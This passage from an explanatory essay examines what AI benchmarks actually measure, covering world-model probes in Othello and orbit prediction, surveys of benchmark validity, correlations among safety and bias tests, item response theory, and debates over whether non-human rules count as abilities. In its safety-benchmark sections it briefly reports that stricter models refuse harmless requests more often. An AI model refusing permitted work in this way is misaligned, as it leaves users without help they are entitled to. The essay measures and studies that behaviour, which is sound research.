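
The probe is easiest to check in Othello, a board game in which different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves, then used two measures. Let f be a network after further training on a small set of examples, and let x and y be two sequences of moves:

same board treated alike = P( f(x) = f(y), given that x and y lead to the same board )

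different boards told apart = 1 − P( f(x) = f(y), given that x and y lead to different boards )

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer's top-ranked moves were nearly always legal, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right, because it had kept roughly the information required for the task it learned first.

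Across the models, higher probe scores went with better results on three new tasks about the board, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. But a transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored about the same as the trained one on the first probe measure and better on the second, 0.84 against 0.62, even though it did worse on all three tasks. The trained transformer correctly identified which player had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect, and a model with a low score on the orbit probe could also have useful knowledge that the probe missed.

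### Kepler's rule and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the orbit network's trouble with forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, initially random. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. When they looked inside the network for the shape of a circular orbit, they found four fuzzy clusters. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

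Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, without bins, and varied how many past positions the networks could see. Newton's mechanics needs only two. If a planet is at position r now and was at r₋ one short time step Δt ago, its next position is approximately

r₊ ≈ 2r − r₋ − (GM r / |r|³) Δt²

where M is the mass of the sun, which sits at the origin. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Fitting an ellipse takes more points.

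They then checked how well a simple formula could read the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the activity inside each network. A score of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Past positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long memory seemed to use Kepler's rule rather than Newton's. It also predicted orbits better, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to small errors in position than a force calculated from two points.

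This partly contradicts the view that the network learned only meaningless heuristics. Fitting an ellipse is an unintended rule if the construct is Newtonian mechanics, but it is a sound way to predict these orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated path was an ellipse, and someone using Kepler's rule could pass any test made of such paths without using Newtonian mechanics. A test could separate the two rules by including a passing star that pulls a planet off its ellipse.

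Liu and colleagues' evidence also has limits. They studied a simpler problem, in which the sun never moves and always has the same mass, so their networks didn't have to learn how force depends on mass. They found ellipse-fitting in new networks, so the original network may have made its predictions another way. Reading a quantity from a network's activity shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Altering the quantity and checking how the predictions change, as Anthropic's researchers did with the last digits, would be stronger evidence.

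In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues kept the bins but changed other parts of the training. They gave networks 25 examples of the force on each orbit and measured the angle between the predicted and true directions. The average cosine of that angle, which would be 1 if every direction were right, was 0.337 for the plain network. It was 0.544 for a network that used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how the same planet's representation changes over time. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, so this network was still far from Newton's law. The comparison uses only one training run for each network.

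In that study, the networks that predicted orbits more accurately did not always capture the physics better. The network with the extra training predicted orbits more accurately on average than one that used only relative positions, but angular momentum, which is constant in a real planet's orbit, varied more in its predictions. A third design made the most accurate predictions, though it had no training on forces before the force test and was not the best at learning them.

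## What reviews of many AI benchmarks have found

Vafa and colleagues needed specially designed experiments to find out what one network had learned about gravity, and few benchmarks are studied that closely. Surveys cover far more benchmarks in less detail. Some researchers have counted how often designers give any evidence of what their scores mean. Others have compared the same models' scores on dozens of tests to find out which benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

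### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues searched the papers of six leading conferences for new tests of language models. A keyword search found 2,189 papers, a language model cut the list to 522, and 29 experts kept 445. For each paper, an expert then answered questions about what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

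About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so 59 per cent of all the papers had a contested definition or none. Some 47 per cent gave no evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

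The review recorded what designers wrote about their benchmarks, and a good test can come with a poor paper. It therefore can't support the conclusion in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review's percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

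Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which would help to expose unintended rules. They advise designers to test separately any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, such as following a strict answer format. They also advise rewording questions, keeping some secret, and sampling from the whole range of the task. For instance, a benchmark that reuses a calculator-free mathematics exam contains numbers that the examiners chose to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict success with larger numbers.

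They also recommend studying the wrong answers to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason. This is sensible, but it misses unintended rules that produce right answers. On ConceptARC, more of o3's unintended rules led to right grids than to wrong ones, so a designer would also need to read a sample of the right answers.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding, before gathering any evidence, whether a claim is about a construct, such as reasoning, or a criterion, which is an outcome that matters in itself. A company that only wants a model to answer its customers' questions can test it on a sample of those questions and doesn't need a theory of reasoning.

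### Convergent and discriminant validity

Only 35 per cent of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar. Psychologists have long relied on such comparisons. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they differ from scores on tests of other constructs. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each construct by more than one method, since two tests may agree only because they share a format.

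Suppose a school tests arithmetic and spelling, each by multiple choice and in writing. These invented correlations show a good result and a bad one:

| Pair of tests | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: multiple choice and written | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Spelling: multiple choice and written | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Multiple choice: arithmetic and spelling | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Written: arithmetic and spelling | 0.20 | 0.65 |

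Pupils who do well on one arithmetic test should tend to do well on the other, whatever the format. If scores depend more on the format than on the subject, the multiple-choice tests may mostly measure skill at eliminating options.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped benchmarks whose designers claimed to measure similar things. They excluded eight benchmarks whose scores hardly separated the models or were distorted by formatting problems. For every pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse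 of the other.

Scores on benchmarks of the same capability correlated well, but scores on reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with scores on knowledge tests as with each other. The reasoning tests therefore showed convergent validity without discriminant validity. Safety benchmarks often lacked convergent validity too, as many correlations between benchmarks measuring the same thing, whether refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content, were close to zero or negative.

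A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of a free answer, or marking by another language model) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Similarly, in tests of racial and gender bias, a benchmark's gender questions tended to rank the models more like its own race questions than like another benchmark's gender questions.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score, which combines five separate signs that need not correlate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validity checks across safety benchmarks ill-posed because the benchmarks target different harms. But if that is right, a developer can't cite a single benchmark as evidence that a model is safe in general.

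In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that three factors explained 77 per cent of the variation between models on eight safety benchmarks, compared with 47 per cent for a single factor. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Stricter models did better on tests of refusing harmful requests and worse on a test of answering harmless ones.

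However, the three groups also differ in how their benchmarks score answers. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use a language model as the judge. The two in the contextual-harm group search for fixed strings of text, and the two in the truthfulness group use other automatic scorers. Some of the apparent difference between the three kinds of safety could therefore come from the scoring methods.

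### A bias test that follows reasoning

In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

To find out which kind of test BBQ resembles, Desai and colleagues calculated

average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

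where |ρ| is the size of the rank correlation, ignoring its sign. The result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so its rankings followed the reasoning tests more closely. This matters because companies that release new models often report no other measure of bias.

In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, models predict whether a person with a given race, gender, age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. They lose marks if their predictions differ by race or gender. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to score lower on this one, perhaps because a model with more information about real inequality predicts larger gaps between groups.

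Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation doesn't adjust for general capability. Because the bias benchmarks agree so little with one another, any bias test on which capable models do better is likely to look like a reasoning test. BBQ could look like one even if better reasoning really did make models less prone to stereotypes. However, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, stayed much closer to its own group than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

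### BenchMIRT

A benchmark's questions may also differ in what they measure, which a total score hides. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from psychological testing, estimates the properties of each question from a table of who passed it. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability that a model passes a question is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

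Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the American research institute released in September 2026, allows for several abilities at once. With two, the usual formula is

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Suppose a question depends slightly on safety (a₁ = 0.2) and heavily on reasoning (a₂ = 1.5), with d = 1. A model with a safety level of 2 and a reasoning level of 0 passes 35 per cent of the time. With the levels reversed, it passes 88 per cent of the time. A designer might label this a safety question, although the result depends mostly on reasoning. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the method estimates them by finding the values that best account for the observed passes and failures.

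Ai2 applied the method to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched the dimension their designers would expect, but BBQ scores tracked general reasoning much more than safety, which supports Desai and colleagues' result.

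Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, also correlated with reasoning, but in the opposite direction. The test counts failing to give the dangerous answer as the desired result, so a weak model can look safe because it knows little. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, results for phishing email requests correlated with the safety dimension, but results for copyrighted song lyrics were much less related to it.

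The method finds questions whose results are correlated, but people have to decide what those questions have in common. Finding two dimensions across six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks is also not very surprising. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few for HarmBench but could not identify the others.

### What correlations can't separate

General capability raises most scores together, which can make unrelated tests appear to converge. If two tests correlate with general capability at r₁ and r₂, and have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is

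r₁₂ = r₁ × r₂

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9, the tests correlate at 0.81, about as strongly as the two arithmetic tests in the good result above. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the main component that all the benchmarks share. That would remove the false agreement, but if reasoning makes up much of general capability, it would also remove much of what a reasoning test should measure.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities that standard methods extract from benchmark scores often reflect little more than a model's size. His alternative lets size influence the abilities, which then influence the scores, with some measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the usual factor models did, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws, which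 relate performance to size.

Even with a perfect correction for size, two benchmarks could agree because both allow a similar shortcut. The hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, for example, contain similar clues to the answers. A model that looks only for those clues should do fairly well on both benchmarks, and so should one that compares the premise with the hypothesis. We would expect the benchmarks to agree in either case. If the models that have the ability are also the ones that have learned the shortcut, the pattern of passes and failures can look the same whichever they use. Adding more models helps only if some have the ability without the shortcut, or the shortcut without the ability.

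### Item-level data

When models differ in their habits, results for individual questions can reveal an unsuspected rule. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an older collection of reasoning tests. In one task, the model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, among other facts, and must answer what Emily is afraid of.

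A statistical analysis sorted the questions into three groups by which models tended to get them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another, and nearly all those with "mouse" or "cat" fell into the third. The deduction is the same whichever animal is the answer, so some models apparently favored particular animals. A model might pick "wolf" because people fear wolves. McCoy and colleagues had to guess that models were using word overlap before they could write HANS, but this analysis found the pattern without a prior guess.

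The paper therefore proposes that researchers publish every question, response and score in a standard format. Its own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Published questions can end up in training data, so the paper suggests holding some back, restricting access or delaying publication. It adds that the responses already exist, so most of the extra work is converting, checking and uploading them.

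Such data can also reveal faulty questions, as test publishers' trials with pupils do. If models that do well on the rest of a test tend to fail one question, its answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses responses from 114 models to look for such errors. But if a shortcut works on most of a benchmark, models that rely on it will score well overall and fail the few questions where it doesn't work, so those questions will look faulty. Deleting them automatically would remove the questions that can expose the shortcut, while making the benchmark appear to improve.

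### Rankings without a clear meaning

A benchmark may be useful even if nobody can say exactly what its scores mean. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the 2010s, researchers improved image classifiers by competing on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The classifiers' accuracy changed on other picture sets, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. Someone choosing between two designs could therefore rely on the ranking without settling whether either one really recognised dogs.

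Hardt thinks this works less well for language models, because developers choose different training data. One model may beat another only because it was trained on more material like the test. He also warns that adding a weak model to a leaderboard that combines many different tasks can change the ranking of the best models.

To compare the models more fairly, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained each of 61 fairly small models on a benchmark's own practice examples before testing it, for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88 per cent of model pairs on average,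 up from 76 per cent.

This is more useful for choosing which model to train further than for finding out what a model can do now. Zhang and colleagues also gave every model the same chance to learn a benchmark's shortcuts. One of their 24 benchmarks was MultiNLI, and earlier models learned to rely on word overlap from its training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on those examples, and the copies scored almost the same on MultiNLI but very differently on HANS.

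## Whether a different rule can count as the ability

The 100 copies of BERT that scored alike on MultiNLI but differently on HANS had learned rules that worked over different ranges of cases. Some people judge an unintended rule only by this range. Others also care how it works, and a third group suspects that this concern is often just a bias towards human methods.

Suppose a school tests two computer systems on which of two fractions is larger. The test has 50 pairs of fractions below one, and the fractions in each pair share a numerator or a denominator, such as 3/4 and 3/7, or 5/8 and 7/8. The designer has in mind the method pupils learn, which is to give both fractions the same denominator. Both systems score 50 out of 50.

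System A picks the fraction with the smaller gap between its numerator and denominator. For 3/4 and 3/7 the gaps are 1 and 4, so it picks 3/4. This always works for fractions below one that share a numerator or a denominator, but it fails for 1/2 and 7/9, where the gaps are 1 and 2 although 7/9 is larger.

System B treats each fraction a/b as the slope of a line and picks the fraction whose line has the larger angle, arctan(a/b). The line for 3/4 rises at 36.9 degrees and the line for 2/3 at 33.7 degrees. A larger fraction always gives a larger angle, so B's rule gives the right answer for every pair, even though it isn't the rule schools teach.

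### Judging a rule by its reach

On the simplest view, a rule that succeeds wherever the ability should succeed is the ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) come close to this view in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, where they object to dismissing a model's strategy because it differs from a human one. They argue that a model with a general algorithm for addition could be competent at it, however strange the algorithm, but a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not be, because it could not handle new ones. By this standard, B can compare fractions and A can't.

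The difficulty is that someone has to decide which problems the ability should cover. If the school only needs to compare fractions that share a number, A's rule is enough. The school's 50 items also gave no reason to prefer B.

A different objection is that equal results do not show equal competence. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for crediting an AI system with the competence that explains human behaviour just because its results match. Their main target is Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. On one standard decision task, models without this training, given only information about how the task worked, matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur.

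This is a good reply to the claim that B compares fractions the way people do, but a weaker one to the claim that B can compare them at all. Da Pelo and colleagues themselves mention that an aeroplane flies by entirely different mechanisms from a bird. The aeroplane can still fly, even though it is a poor explanation of how birds do.

### What it is to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a more exact definition, cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). They say a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

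Here, "trying" means roughly that aiming at the task best explains the system's output, and it need not involve an intention. A tester can check this by changing the question. Changes that matter to the task should change the answer, and changes that don't, such as replacing "larger" with "bigger", should not. If the pair 1/2 and 1/9 becomes 1/2 and 7/9, the answer should change, but A still picks 1/2. A lacks the capability whether we describe it as trying to compare fractions and failing, or as doing something else that happens to give the right answers on the test.

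The condition about trying also separates ability from willingness, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to carry them out. The same condition lets testers choose the best prompt for each model without making the test meaningless. If a prompt contains the answer, a success with that prompt doesn't count, because copying explains the output better than solving the problem does.

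If training could stop a model from ever attempting a task, under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The definition would then count the model as having the ability, but many people would say that it had lost the ability. The definition also gives no reason to prefer the school method to B's angle method, because both succeed on the same fractions.

### Rules that people have to work with

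Beger and colleagues found that models produced some of their correct grids on ConceptARC using unintended rules. They describe these rules as mismatched with the intended ones rather than incorrect, and accept that non-human reasoning is sometimes desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that models need to grasp the abstractions people use if they are to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways people understand, which matters when people and models work together.

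B shows why this could matter even for a rule that works in a very wide range of cases. Suppose B rounds its angles to the nearest hundredth of a degree. The fractions 99/100 and 100/101 both come to 44.71 degrees, so B treats them as equal. A pupil can see that 100/101 is larger, because it is 1/101 below 1 and 99/100 is 1/100 below 1. A teacher who assumed that B worked like a good pupil would not expect this error.

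However, the teacher could easily predict those errors after learning B's rule. The teacher needs to know the rule, and people usually know a human rule already. An explanation can also be useful without matching the method. B could explain that 3/4 is 9/12 and 2/3 is 8/12, and a pupil would learn something from that. But the explanation would be unfaithful, like the language model's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59. A teacher who relied on B's explanation would look for mistakes in steps B didn't take.

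So the argument is strong for a tutor or a colleague and weak for a program that only has to mark answers. It shows that the school may want more than the ability to compare fractions, not that B lacks that ability.

### Two forms of anthropocentric bias

Researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human qualities too readily. Millière and Rathkopf think the opposite mistake gets too little attention, and describe two forms of it.

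The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model which fails a test always lacks the ability. The failure may instead come from a demand of the test, such as having to judge a sentence's grammar explicitly, or from too little computation, as when a student can solve a problem with pen and paper but not in their head. In one experiment they describe, a model had to complete a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for some jars. It preferred the wrong word, "jars", after a few internal steps and the right one after more. A third possible cause is that one process in a network interferes with another. Small networks trained on a form of addition have developed a general method while memorised answers still interfered with it.

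Voudouris and colleagues add an example from arithmetic. Language models read text in chunks, and a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk. This makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward for reasons that have little to do with addition, and models do much better when researchers reduce the chunking problem.

A sympathetic tester could excuse any failure this way. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf require that an auxiliary demand lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability. An experiment can settle whether the demand lowers performance, but people can still disagree about whether it is independent, as they did over whether counting is part of solving letter-string analogies. A's mistakes are easier to judge because they follow the gap rule exactly, which trouble reading the fractions would not explain.

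The second form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that any substantive difference from the human strategy shows that a model lacks generality, even when it performs as well as people or better. Rejecting B because it measures angles would be a clear example. Beger and colleagues do not make this assumption, since they examine whether particular rules generalise and accept non-human methods for some purposes.

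There is also a good reason to be more careful with unfamiliar methods. Examiners know the mistakes humans usually make, and according to the argument about keystone sets, a short test may rule out only those mistakes. An unfamiliar rule therefore needs more testing, including items that no examiner of children would think of. If it passes, its strangeness is no longer much reason to doubt it.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that humans are the only proper standard of comparison, since they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are a reasonable starting point but should not be necessary conditions. If the definition of an ability includes how humans physically implement it, no experiment could show that a computer has it.

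Their reply works for comparing fractions, but less well when a test is explicitly meant to measure something humanlike. Chollet wrote that ARC could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Using humanlike abstractions is part of the construct in such a test, so it isn't biased to ask whether a model used them.

People can also judge mistakes unfairly by comparing non-human performance with an inflated idea of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while ignoring the mistakes people make.

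### Matching the conditions

Firestone proposes that researchers match the constraints on humans and machines, or allow for them, before concluding that the two differ. His examples come from image-recognition networks of the late 2010s, which could give a picture a completely different label after changes too small for people to see.

One remedy is to give the machine human limits. In one study, researchers processed pictures through a model of the human retina before passing them to networks, then looked for changes to the pictures that would still fool the networks. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add doglike features that people could see, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

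People can also be tested under the machine's limits. Networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list and could not answer "black and white stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. This is modest evidence that people and networks see the patterns alike, since people can pick the least bad label without seeing a crossword puzzle.

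A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes needs different materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When they chose pieces to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

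Matching can also confirm a difference. Nine networks of the same general type performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Low visual acuity, limited labels and unsuitable pictures did not seem to explain this, so Firestone took it as a real difference in competence, at least for networks of that design.

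Language tests can be just as uneven. In one comparison, people did better than models at grammar in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models did as well as people or better when Lampinen added a few examples to their prompts.

### Hidden ability in small models

Some of the most systematic evidence on auxiliary demands comes from models that are now old. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They measured the same knowledge in two ways, one more demanding than the other.

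Each of the four tasks had a more demanding and a less demanding version. For analogies and for reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer, the model had to write the answer in the more demanding version, and in the other it only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others. For grammar, the model was asked which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The less demanding version compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The fourth task, predicting the last word of a passage, was given with and without an explicit question.

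Where answers were right or wrong, they measured the difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers with the less demanding method, and p₂ is the share with the more demanding one. For example, a small model that scored 50 and 20 per cent would have a gap of 1.39, while a larger model that scored 90 and 80 per cent would have a gap of 0.81.

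The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. A statistical test supported this for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for the reasoning problems. The Pythia models mostly did not follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

Guessing could explain part of the gap between choosing an answer and writing one. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time but will rarely write the correct answer by luck. Guessing can't explain the word-prediction result, because both methods measured the probability of the same correct word.

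None of these models were trained to follow instructions or reason at length, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's leading models. The general problem remains, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent work that tests whether a model can track someone's false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

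### The two systems again

| View | Can A compare fractions? | Can B? |
|---|---|---|
| Only reach matters | no | yes |
| The system would reliably succeed if it tried | no | yes |
| People must be able to work with the rule | no | yes for marking, doubtful for tutoring |
| Only human methods count | no | no |

All four views reject A if the school wants it to compare more than pairs of fractions that share a number. The pair 1/2 and 7/9 would show why, so an item like that is worth adding whichever view the school holds. The verdicts on B differ even when everyone knows exactly how it works, so testing it on more fractions would not resolve the disagreement. The school would have to say whether it wants correct comparisons, a tutor, or a model of how pupils think.

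Rounding the angles makes B imperfect but hardly changes the first two verdicts. For fractions below one with denominators up to 50, comparing angles rounded to a hundredth of a degree always identifies the larger fraction. The school could accept B for its own syllabus and reject it for work with much larger numbers. If the school accepts pupils who make occasional slips, it can't reasonably reject B just because B sometimes fails on fractions as close as 99/100 and 100/101.
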